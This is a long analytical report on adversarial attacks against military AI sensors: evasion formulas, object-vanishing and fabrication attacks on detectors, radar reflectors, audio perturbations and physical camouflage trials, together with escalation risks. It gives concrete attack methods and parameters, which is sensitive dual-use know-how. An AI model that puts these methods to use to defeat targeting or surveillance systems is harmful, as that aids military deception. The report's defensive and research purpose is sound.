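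In the future that Kunertova considers most plausible, NATO can manage the risks with disciplined cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply. Good passwords and prompt software updates will keep intruders away from training data, but they don't protect against a painted vehicle or a false post on social media. Two of the four attacks that the experts list as most likely, blinding sensors and spreading misinformation, don't require a break-in.

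The study draws on published documents, background interviews and one closed workshop in Washington, where participants discussed only unclassified matters. These methods can show what informed people expect and whether they agree, but not how often attacks occur or succeed. Experts who have read the same few essays may also agree for that reason alone.

### Escalation and attribution

Suppose a state's warning system stops reporting a rival's mobile missile launchers during a crisis. Fresh snow may have caused the model to miss them. The rival may have hidden them, as any state might in a crisis, or it may have sabotaged the model because it is about to strike. The operator sees the same empty list in all three cases, though each calls for a different response.

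RAND Europe found that this ambiguity creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust, and that the spread of attack tools to non-state groups adds suspects. Kunertova notes that an adversary can exploit the ambiguity by passing off an attack as a malfunction. According to the July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities*, existing incident response plans largely omit manipulated inputs and attacks on a model's integrity, and organisations have no clear way to detect such incidents, trace them or repair the damage.

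Some kinds of attack are harder to attribute than others. If a dummy launcher stands in a field that the enemy holds, the enemy almost certainly put it there. Poisoned training data could come from a supplier's employee, a criminal or any of several states, and the operator may discover the problem years later. Planted reports are harder to attribute than the launcher but easier than the poisoned data. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven crisis games in which players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese propaganda campaign that later escalated to physical attacks. The players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. The games concerned domestic unrest rather than military sensors, so they support the point only by analogy.

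Even an attempt to study a model can cause alarm. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers intrusions that could reveal how to defeat a machine-learning defence. The intruder may only want to know how its own forces would look to the enemy's detector, but the victim may treat the intrusion as a grave threat whatever the motive, and in a crisis this could speed the path to conflict.

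The danger is greatest near nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) examined AI in nuclear command, control and communications through interviews, panels and a table-top exercise. Participants shared the concern that poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers or lead them to escalate unintentionally. Some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so RAND Europe warns that an attack on the conventional side could accidentally reach the nuclear side. An adversary that wanted only to protect its tanks from air strikes might then appear to be preparing for nuclear war. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* similarly argues that poisoned data may do far more damage than the attacker intended.

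Some evidence points the other way. Participants in the Atlantic Council's workshop considered a scenario in which a swarm of AI-enabled drones attacks the Baltic region. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare as first responses, and they judged escalation by the target, the physical damage and the casualties, regardless of whether the weapons used AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in 2023, in which different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

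These results are reassuring about AI as a weapon, but neither exercise tested what happens when someone corrupts the AI that decision-makers rely on. The Baltic scenario was about a drone attack, and the CSIS games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. A closer test would give some players false warnings and others accurate ones, tell neither group which it had received, and compare how often each decided to strike.

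## Laboratory experiments on manipulated images, radar and audio

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers published thousands of papers on fooling neural networks, according to Zhang and colleagues at RAND. In a typical experiment, a researcher alters stored images, radar data or audio recordings on a computer and measures how much worse a model performs.

### How an evasion attack is computed

Computing an evasion attack is much like training a model, except that the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the model. Both processes use a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. In training, software calculates how each of the model's weights, its internal numbers, affects the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same software to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows,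 for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and limits the size of the change so that people do not notice it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put these steps into one formula, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

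Here x is the original image, J the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so almost every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε. In one example, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, changed the label that Google's GoogLeNet classifier gave to a photograph.

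Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. A launcher scores 0.9, and the detection threshold is 0.8. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.031 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.031 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 0.31, to 0.59, and the detector misses the launcher. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.003, because most of its effects cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though more complex, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold.

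The fast gradient sign method was designed for speed and takes a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a stronger version that takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and keeping the total change within the same limit.

### Making an object detector report nothing

An object detector needs a more complicated loss than a classifier, because it produces a list of objects instead of a single label. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain their attack using YOLOv3, a widely used detector. YOLOv3 first proposes many candidate boxes. Each has a position, a size, a probability Ĉ that it contains any object, and a probability for each class of object. The detector then discards duplicates and boxes with low confidence.

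To make objects vanish, the attacker computes the loss as if the correct answer were an empty picture, then changes the image to reduce that loss. An empty picture has no objects to locate or name, so those parts of the loss drop out. Apart from a constant factor, the objective becomes:

minimise −Σᵢ log(1 − Ĉᵢ(x + δ)), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

The change to the image is δ, and the sum covers all the candidate boxes. The sum is smallest when every Ĉ is close to 0. No box then passes the detection threshold, so the detector reports nothing.

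Chow and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to ε = 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, and allowed ten rounds of changes. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the attack cut YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP) from 83.4 to 0.3 per cent. mAP measures both whether a detector finds objects and whether it names them correctly, so it falls when the detector mistakes a tank for a lorry as well as when it misses the tank.

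A universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every picture, was less effective and left an mAP of 14.2 per cent. But an attacker can prepare such a pattern in advance and add it to each frame of live video in about a thousandth of a second.

### What knowledge of the model is worth

All these attacks need the gradient, which an adversary can compute exactly only with a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is without a copy. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as ships, trucks and dogs. The network labelled 73 per cent of clean pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker different amounts of information. An attacker without the model trained a substitute and used its gradient to compute the changes to the pictures.

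| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% | 65 |
| Its training data and its design | 10% | 63 |
| Its design only | 15% | 58 |
| Its training data only | 16% | 57 |
| None of these | 18% | 55 |

Random guesses among ten classes would be correct 10 per cent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model made it nearly useless. This is the RAND study's strongest evidence for concern about black-box attacks.

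The experiment probably understates the value of secrecy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. But an army's photographs of its own vehicles would differ from the enemy's satellite images in more than sharpness, because the angle, distance and light would also differ. A stronger attack than the single-step method might also have made better use of full knowledge of the model, although accuracy was already down to 8 per cent and could not have fallen much further.

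### Military vehicles in infrared and visible light

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of the Dutch research institute TNO tested universal perturbations on military targets. They used a public video database of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun, a pickup and an SUV, each filmed driving in a circle at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. One camera recorded visible light by day, and another recorded mid-wave infrared, which shows heat, by day and night.

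The team trained YOLOv3 to find the vehicles. With full knowledge of the detector, they then computed a perturbation using only two of the vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV. Adding it to daytime infrared video of the other seven cut mAP by a median of more than 95 per cent. The T-72's score fell from 0.79 to zero. In a preliminary test with the same limit on pixel changes, the share of vehicles detected dropped from 70 to 4 per cent, so the low mAP reflected missed vehicles and not just wrong labels.

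The pattern's effect depended heavily on how much each pixel could change. With a limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255, the team found the pattern hard to see and highly effective, but with a limit of 4 steps the detector still found 72 per cent of the vehicles. Random noise at 8 steps cut the mAP by less than 1 per cent, so the detector failed because of the computed pattern rather than pixel changes in general.

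A perturbation computed from vehicles at 1,500 metres also worked at other distances. The paper's summary also gives a median cut of more than 95 per cent for this test, but the median in its detailed results for the seven other distances is about 90 per cent. The smallest cut was 78 per cent, at 2,500 metres.

The attack was much less effective when the team moved a perturbation from one sensor to another. The table gives the average cut in mAP.

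| Perturbation computed on | Daytime infrared | Night infrared | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

An adversary who prepared for the wrong camera would have achieved little. Each sensor had its own separately trained detector, so the fall could come from the different camera, the different model or both. It is still far steeper than the ten-point gap between attackers with full knowledge and those with none in RAND's test, where attacker and operator used much the same pictures. Van Lier and colleagues say they do not know how well such patterns work against better detectors or in rain and haze.

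An adversary could not reproduce this attack by painting a vehicle, because the pattern covers the whole frame, including the ground and the sky. Other infrared attacks use objects that an adversary could put in the scene. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) lists heat-emitting bulbs, clothing that masks body heat, and simple patches that fooled both pedestrian and vehicle detectors. Fine patterns are hard to make in heat. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), sharp edges blur and temperatures drift, so most earlier attacks only hid heat or altered it in a few places.

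### What digital access assumes

The adversary in the TNO attack needs the model to compute the pattern, and might get it from an insider, by theft, or by taking apart captured hardware. The adversary also needs to alter the video between the camera and the model to apply the pattern, perhaps through a corrupted software update or during maintenance. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, but they think the possible damage makes it tempting.

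An intruder who controls the video could use a simpler method, for example replaying old footage of empty ground. The advantage of the computed pattern is that people watching the screen still see the real scene, including any vehicles, and may trust a detector that reports nothing. But an operator could notice that a detector that normally marks every passing car has stopped marking anything. The pattern also adds fine detail that the camera's optics would not normally produce, which can make compressed video files larger.

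For an adversary without access to the network, digital results are best treated as upper bounds on what the same computed pattern could achieve in the field. In the laboratory, the model receives every pixel exactly as calculated, but dust, shadow, distance and the camera lens all alter how a printed pattern appears to it. RAND's patches cut detection to nearly zero when added to stored images but were much less effective outdoors.

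The figures may understate how well deception can work, because the experiments usually limit the attacker to small changes. An army hiding a launcher has no such limit and can cover it with a tarpaulin.

### Reflectors and jammers against radar

Ordinary paint barely affects the echoes that make up a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, but a corner reflector can change the image cheaply. It consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back towards its source and show up as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on images of ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 57 per cent. Simulated reflectors one foot wide at the centre of the vehicles cut this to 32 per cent, while reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors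 brought its mAP back up to 56 per cent.

The team concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, partly because their bright spots attract attention and may prompt the operator to send a camera. But the retrained detector had learned to handle a reflector in one position, and an adversary can move the reflector.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, found that the position of reflectors strongly affects how well they deceive a classifier. They computed positions and angles for four simulated reflectors on and around a vehicle so that the deception would work from any direction. A classifier that was right 99.6 per cent of the time without reflectors then mislabelled 69 per cent of the images it had previously labelled correctly. Reflectors in random positions that covered the same directions caused it to mislabel 7 per cent of those images, and eight well-placed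 reflectors caused it to mislabel 82 per cent.

Lemeire and colleagues found that a single reflector could fool the classifier up to 99 per cent of the time if the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, but they measured this only on the images they had used to compute the reflector's position. Earlier studies of reflectors assumed the same exact knowledge, so their high success rates are weak evidence of how well reflectors would work for an army that does not know when or from where a satellite will take an image.

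The classifier in these tests had to assign each vehicle one of the ten types, so an attack could make it mistake one vehicle for another but not miss a vehicle entirely. For an operator looking for a particular launcher, however, misidentifying it is as much a false negative as failing to detect it.

Reflector positions computed to fool one classifier also fooled a second 77 per cent of the time, but a third consistently resisted them. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that SAR classifiers rely too heavily on the background because radar images contain so little information about the target. This would help explain why objects beside a vehicle can change its label. The weakness may be partly due to a shortage of data, since armed forces keep much of their radar imagery secret and academics train their models on small public collections. A military model trained on better data could be harder to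 fool.

Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated this reflector attack on a SAR system in flight. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also assumes that the reflectors are placed exactly. The crew might have to rearrange them whenever the vehicle moved.

An adversary can also transmit its own signals. Zhang and colleagues note that a digital radio-frequency memory, which records radar pulses and sends back altered copies, can put noise or false information anywhere in a SAR scene. Because this can fool people as well as models, the researchers see no reason for an adversary with such a device to use a subtle pattern that fools only AI. However, the device needs very accurate tracking of the radar's position.

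*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) used computed radar signals to test black-box attacks on nine AI models that interpret radar signals. It found that attacks transferred better when the computation accounted for how the receiver processes a signal.

### Computed and crude attacks on audio

In RAND's audio tests, the operator intercepts voice messages and uses AI to identify the speaker. The adversary records the messages, so it can alter them before transmission without breaking into a network. Its own side must still be able to understand them.

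The experiment used Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers and a model that identified the right person 82 per cent of the time. It compared a computed attack, the Carlini-Wagner method, with three crude changes.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

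The sampling rate is the number of times per second that the sound is measured in a recording. Reducing it by 10 per cent seriously harmed identification, although listeners did not notice the difference. The operator could respond by training the model on recordings with many different sampling rates.

The comparison understates how well computed attacks can work, because RAND tested Carlini and Wagner's method on software that identifies speakers, while the method was designed to fool software that turns speech into text. Against speech-to-text software, it can succeed every time. The RAND team altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed "continue forward", though the recording sounded the same to people. An operator who read the transcript would miss the retreat and wrongly expect an advance.

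Background noise destroyed the effect of the computed attack when the team played an altered clip into a microphone and sent it by radio. In another radio test, even unaltered speech arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe, so an adversary might get a false negative without doing anything.

Newer methods are more robust. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack that needs only the speaker-recognition model's outputs and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests that played the audio through a loudspeaker. But such tests usually put the loudspeaker close to the microphone in a quiet room.

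Computed changes may also be harder to detect than crude ones. In a statistical comparison, recordings with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate could be distinguished from normal ones, while those altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack were much harder to distinguish. An adversary would probably still choose the crude method for a single urgent message, but a change that the operator never notices could be more useful over months of regular traffic.

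### Creating false objects

Few of these experiments were attempts to make a system report something that was not there. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) found that all existing methods of making a detector report a chosen class worked by causing it to mislabel objects it had already detected.

Fabricating objects is technically no harder than hiding them. In their fabrication attack, Chow and colleagues altered the image to increase the loss relative to the detector's original output. YOLOv3 then drew false, high-confidence boxes across the image, and its mAP fell from 83.4 to 1.4 per cent, almost as far as in the vanishing attack.

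Results from different studies are hard to compare. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, attribute this to a lack of standard evaluation, and *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports the same problem in infrared research. Comparing attacks within one study is safer. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, tested both kinds of attack on an ordinary detector, with the same limit on the total change to each image.

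| Test images | mAP without attack | After vanishing attack | After fabrication attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 78.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Street scenes | 79.8% | 32.7% | 21.1% |
| Runways from flight simulators | 95.1% | 16.0% | 4.3% |

Fabrication did slightly more damage each time. But mAP does not measure the number of false alarms, which an operator who can make only 150 checks needs to know.

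Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, counted both false negatives and false positives. They subtracted a computed pattern from the area around each ship in stored radar images, to imitate a jammer that weakens the ship's echo. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack raised the share of ships missed from 4 to 41 per cent, and false alarms from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. Changing a detector's threshold normally reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, but this attack increased both. The pattern also transferred to other detectors.

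Zhang, Qin and Wang tested only 100 images. They used each ship's known position to place their own pattern but placed the rival patterns at random, so part of their attack's lead may come from better placement. They designed the pattern with jamming in mind but did not build a jammer. The false alarms would be poor decoys because they appeared in images that contained real ships, and an analyst who checked one could find the ship that the detector had missed.

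False objects may receive less attention partly because much of this research concerns driving. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) sets aside fabrication because false traffic lights would produce implausible predictions, and vanishing because a car can carry a map of the real lights. Neither argument works well for mobile launchers, because no map gives their positions and a launcher in a farmyard is plausible. A picture covered in false boxes would be easy to dismiss, so a military adversary would want a few believable objects in places of its choosing.

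*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) used computed posters that look like ordinary road surface to make detectors report obstacles that did not exist. The posters were designed with aerial photographs of real ground so that they would blend in, then inserted into images of driving scenes. A military version would be flat and easier to carry than a plywood dummy launcher, but an analyst who opened the picture would see bare ground and could reject the alarm in seconds. A good dummy takes longer to rule out because it also looks like a launcher to a person. The poster would be more useful against a system that acts before anyone checks the image.

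## Physical trials of patches and camouflage

An adversary who cannot edit the drone's video has to put the computed pattern on the vehicle, or on the ground beside it, where the drone's camera will record it. The pattern changes several times between the adversary's computer and the detector, and physical trials measure how much of its effect remains.

### From the computer to the camera

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than the digital originals. Earlier studies usually penalised colours outside a generic printable set, without measuring the printer they used.

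A decal needs one flat surface, so the vehicle limits the pattern's size. A pattern that stretches across a lorry's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed can exist only in a simulation. Shrestha and colleagues limited theirs to 2 metres across.

Distance then removes detail. The width of an object in the image, in pixels, is

L_px = f · L / d

where L is the object's real width, d its distance from the camera, and f the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. The simulated camera in this study has an f of 711. The decal is therefore 57 pixels wide from a height of 25 metres and 26 pixels wide from 55 metres. Since the computed pattern is 256 cells wide, each pixel blends several cells, and only the coarser shapes reach the model.

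The team measured the loss in simulated pictures, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They counted a success when the model missed a vehicle that it had located without the decal. Seen from almost directly above, the decal succeeded in 69 per cent of pictures from 19 to 30 metres but in only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Over all heights, success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Changes in light had a smaller effect, with success ranging from 11 to 17 per cent across times of day.

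### Optimising over many viewing conditions

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next, which shows it at another size, angle and brightness. Researchers therefore compute a single pattern for many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

P* = arg min_P E_v[S(P, v)]

P is the pattern, v is a random set of viewing conditions, and S(P, v) is the detector's score for the vehicle carrying P under those conditions. E_v is the average over all conditions, and P* is the pattern with the lowest average score. In practice, the software pastes the pattern onto a vehicle in a photograph, then turns, resizes and relights it. The software measures the score, uses the gradient to adjust the pattern slightly, and repeats this thousands of times with new conditions.

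Camouflage can work much better if its designers vary the conditions while computing the pattern. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern meant to hide a person from drones. In digital tests, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time when they varied the person's size during the computation, and 59 per cent when they did not.

A pattern designed to work in all conditions is less effective in any particular one. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated images, and all 24 decals succeeded. The single decal they had computed for all vehicles and conditions succeeded in 10 of the 24 images. An army that paints a vehicle has to use a general pattern like this one, because it doesn't know which picture the enemy will take.

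### RAND's drone trial with a Jeep

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property in high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The trial favoured the adversary because the team computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors and made them robust to changes in scale.

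In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors, but at 100 feet the printed patches only made detectors mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the detectors located the whole Jeep again. Even at 100 feet, an operator would have seen boxes on the Jeep, so the patches would not have hidden it.

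The two tests are harder to compare because the scenery and the vehicle changed along with the patches. For the digital test, the researchers pasted patches into the image collections they had used to train the detectors, not into their footage of the Jeep. They also give no success rates for the printed patches at different heights, so the 100-foot limit is an observation about one camera and one set of patches.

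### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch could not hide a moving vehicle from video. If a patch fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average in video shot at 30 frames per second. They write that a clever algorithm could build an accurate track of the vehicle from such detections.

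According to a note to the report, the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that the patch's chance of failing in one frame doesn't depend on whether it failed in others. The long-run average of one detection per 100 frames holds without this assumption, but the spread of detections over time depends on it, and so does the chance that a drone watching briefly gets any.

Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so treating them as independent overstates the chance of detection. A drone that films for 10 seconds records 300 frames. If each frame had an independent 1 per cent chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If the detector's result can change only once a second, there are ten independent chances instead of 300, and the probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent.

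| How long each result lasts | Chance of a detection in 10 seconds | Chance of a detection in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | Almost 100% |
| One second | 10% | 45% |
| The whole flight past | 1% | 1% |

There is some evidence that results persist. Shrestha and colleagues photographed model vehicles from seven camera positions and found that one position accounted for nearly all of the average fall in the detector's confidence. A drone that hovers with the same view of a parked vehicle may therefore get the same result for a long time. A circling drone views the vehicle from new angles, so the bottom row of the table is too favourable to the adversary in that case. The right figure lies somewhere in between, and none of these trials measured it.

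An isolated detection is also hard to use. A vehicle driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the tracking software has to link two sightings that far apart. If the detector raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames, the real sightings are no more frequent than the false ones.

RAND's argument is stronger for weaker patches. If a patch fools the detector in 90 per cent of frames and each result lasts a second, the chance of a detection within 10 seconds is 65 per cent. The argument does not apply to a satellite that takes one picture and moves on, because the patch needs to work only once.

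### Roof sheets and ground strips

An Australian team had already reported better results for the adversary. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested two patch layouts on three full-size cars. One was a sheet of coated paper on the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long. The team filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the 100 feet (30 metres) at which RAND's patches stopped working.

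The detector was a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures of cars, and the team had full knowledge of it. The roof sheets lowered the detector's average score by 66 to 80 per cent on the street and by 25 to 79 per cent in the car park. The ground strips, which the team tested only on the street, lowered the score by 57 per cent for one car and 25 per cent for another. Du and colleagues concluded that such attacks are a realistic threat.

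A patch causes a miss only if it lowers the object's score below the detection threshold. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the threshold is 0.5, a fall of 66 per cent brings the score to about 0.31 and hides the car. A fall of 25 per cent leaves it at about 0.68, so the system still reports the car.

The outdoor trial also did not test random patterns for comparison. In the digital version of the car-park test, random patterns of the same size lowered scores by 51 per cent. In the real car park, the computed sheets lowered scores by less than that for two of the three cars. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore come from covering the roof, whatever the cover looks like.

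Woo and Lee (2026) compared the layouts again in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They took their physical results from Du and colleagues, whom they credit, so the two papers describe the same outdoor trial. In their new digital tests, strips around the car lowered scores by 86 per cent and roof sheets by 73 per cent, whereas roof sheets had lowered scores more outdoors.

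Woo and Lee suggest a plausible reason. The strips work by disturbing the detector's view of the surroundings, and this depends on their exact position relative to the car. On a computer that position is exact, but on a real street a strip can lie slightly crooked or a shadow can cover part of it. A roof sheet moves with the car, so its position relative to the car stays the same.

However, this reversal depends on the measure. In the same digital tests, roof sheets cut the detector's mAP from 56 to 6.0 per cent and ground strips cut it to 7.5 per cent, so by mAP the roof sheet was already the better layout before anyone printed it. The lesson about exact positioning may still be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. A random pattern on the roof also cut the mAP to 20 per cent, which again shows that a cover can greatly weaken detection without an adversarial pattern.

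### Comparing a computed decal with an ordinary one

Shrestha and colleagues built this comparison into their simulation. For every vehicle with a computed decal, they made a second picture with an ordinary decal of the same size. Subtracting the ordinary decals' success rate from that of the computed decals shows how much the computation added.

Against object detectors, the computed decals worked only slightly better than ordinary ones. They hid 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles that each of four detectors could otherwise find, while ordinary decals hid 1 to 5 per cent. The difference was never more than 2.6 percentage points. With one detector, the decal computed for printable colours hid 5.3 per cent of vehicles and the ordinary one hid 4.9 per cent. The paper attributes between half and nine tenths of the apparent success to the presence of an object, but its table gives a share of only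 about a third for one of the four detectors.

The results were very different for some segmentation models. The computed decal defeated one of them 77 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for the ordinary decal, so the computed pattern accounted for most of the effect. An added object can also help the model's operator. On a box truck with a large plain body, the ordinary decal improved another model's outline of the vehicle in 98 per cent of the pictures, apparently because it added a recognisable feature.

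The team then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each from the same position with and without it. Scale models are a reasonable substitute in one respect, because by the formula above, a vehicle 18 times smaller looks the same size in a picture taken from 18 times closer. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched heights covered in the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

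The true success rate could be above zero even though all 21 attempts failed. The team gives 0.133 as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate the chance of 21 failures, (1 − 0.133)^21, is 5 per cent. The simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, which is just inside the bound and would produce 21 failures in a row about 7 per cent of the time.

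The bound assumes 21 independent attempts, but the pictures came from only seven camera positions. If the position determines the result, there were effectively seven attempts, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.35. One attempt did succeed, in a picture taken from closer than the simulated range, which fits the finding that decals work best at short distances. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

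They note that two other studies also found a loss of effect between the computer and the real world. One is by Hartnett and colleagues, and because Hartnett also co-wrote RAND's report, that study may well use the same Jeep. The other is Woo and Lee's paper, whose outdoor figures Du and colleagues took as evidence of a realistic threat. The three studies therefore provide less independent evidence of the loss than they seem to.

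### Camouflage over the whole surface

The highest success rates in the 2026 vehicle trials come from a pattern that covers the entire vehicle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, computed a camouflage pattern to fool several detectors at once. When fooling two detectors required opposite changes to the pattern, their method adjusted the two gradients to find a change that worked against both. They printed the pattern on matte film and wrapped it around a 1:18 model car.

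The camouflage succeeded 66 per cent of the time against the detectors used to compute it. Against detectors not used to compute it, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time for one family of designs and 71 per cent for another. These rates are only about ten percentage points below those in the simulation. They are also good evidence that the camouflage transfers to other models, which matters because an adversary will seldom have the operator's own model.

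Liu and colleagues compared the wrapped car with a normal one, but not with a car wrapped in an arbitrary bright pattern. A detector that has learned what cars look like might fail on either wrapped car, so the comparison doesn't show that computing the pattern caused the failure. This hardly matters to an army that only wants to hide a vehicle. If any strange paint scheme works half the time, an adversary can use one without knowing anything about AI.

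Yan and colleagues tested their pattern on a full-size target. They printed it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, and a drone filmed a person wearing them outdoors in varying poses and at varying distances. They report that the clothes still worked against five detectors. However, they had computed the pattern only for cameras 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, where a drone sees most of the front or back of the body. A drone directly overhead would see mainly the head and shoulders.

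### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Target and pattern | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full-size Jeep with patches | Up to 120 m | Jeep marked as two objects at 30 m, effect lost higher up |
| Du and colleagues | Three full-size cars with roof sheets or ground strips | 40 and 60 m | Scores 25 to 80% lower |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast vehicles with a decal | Equivalent of 21 to 49 m | None hidden in 21 pictures |
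| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model car, whole surface | Varied | 66 to 73% success |

The results in the last column use different measures. A 40 per cent fall in a car's score, from 0.9 to 0.54, would count as a considerable effect in the Australian trial but as a failure in the trial with decals. Coverage also differs, because a decal leaves a vehicle's bonnet, windows and outline visible, while a full wrap changes nearly all the paintwork a camera can see from any side.

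The detectors were not equally good at recognizing vehicles even without decals or patches. Shrestha and colleagues had adapted theirs to the simulated city where they tested the decals, and successful decals usually pushed the score just below the detection threshold. If a detector gives a vehicle a lower score at the start, it takes a smaller change to push that score below the threshold. None of RAND's three detectors had a category for Jeeps, which should have made the Jeep easier to hide, but the patches still failed when it was viewed from higher up.

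The samples are also very small. The Australian team analysed thousands of frames, but they show only three cars in two places, and the sheets worked far better on the blue car than on the white one. More frames of the same cars would not show how well the sheets work on others. A trial could settle the question by putting both computed and random patterns on each of a dozen full-size vehicles, testing several detectors at several heights, and counting the frames in which each detector misses the vehicle.

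### RAND's judgement and the replies to it

Zhang and colleagues rate the risk as low partly because they estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work from realistic distances, so it could protect only stationary targets, not mobile vehicles. They also point out that the adversary needs to know a lot about the model, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper. When they tried to repeat published attacks, many worked but some did not, and they suspect that researchers had picked their best examples.

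How much of a pattern a camera records depends on the lens's focal length as well as the distance. The decal that is 57 pixels wide from 25 metres is just as wide from 250 metres if the focal length is ten times as long. An operator who zooms in far enough to see the vehicle clearly will also record the pattern on its roof.

Detectors seem able to recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than a patch needs to fool them. The Jeep trial supports this, since the detectors located the Jeep at heights where the patches had stopped working. The simulation by Shrestha and colleagues also supports it, since the model could still locate vehicles from above 50 metres but the decal almost never hid them. An operator could exploit this by shrinking the images, but the detector would then miss the smallest targets.

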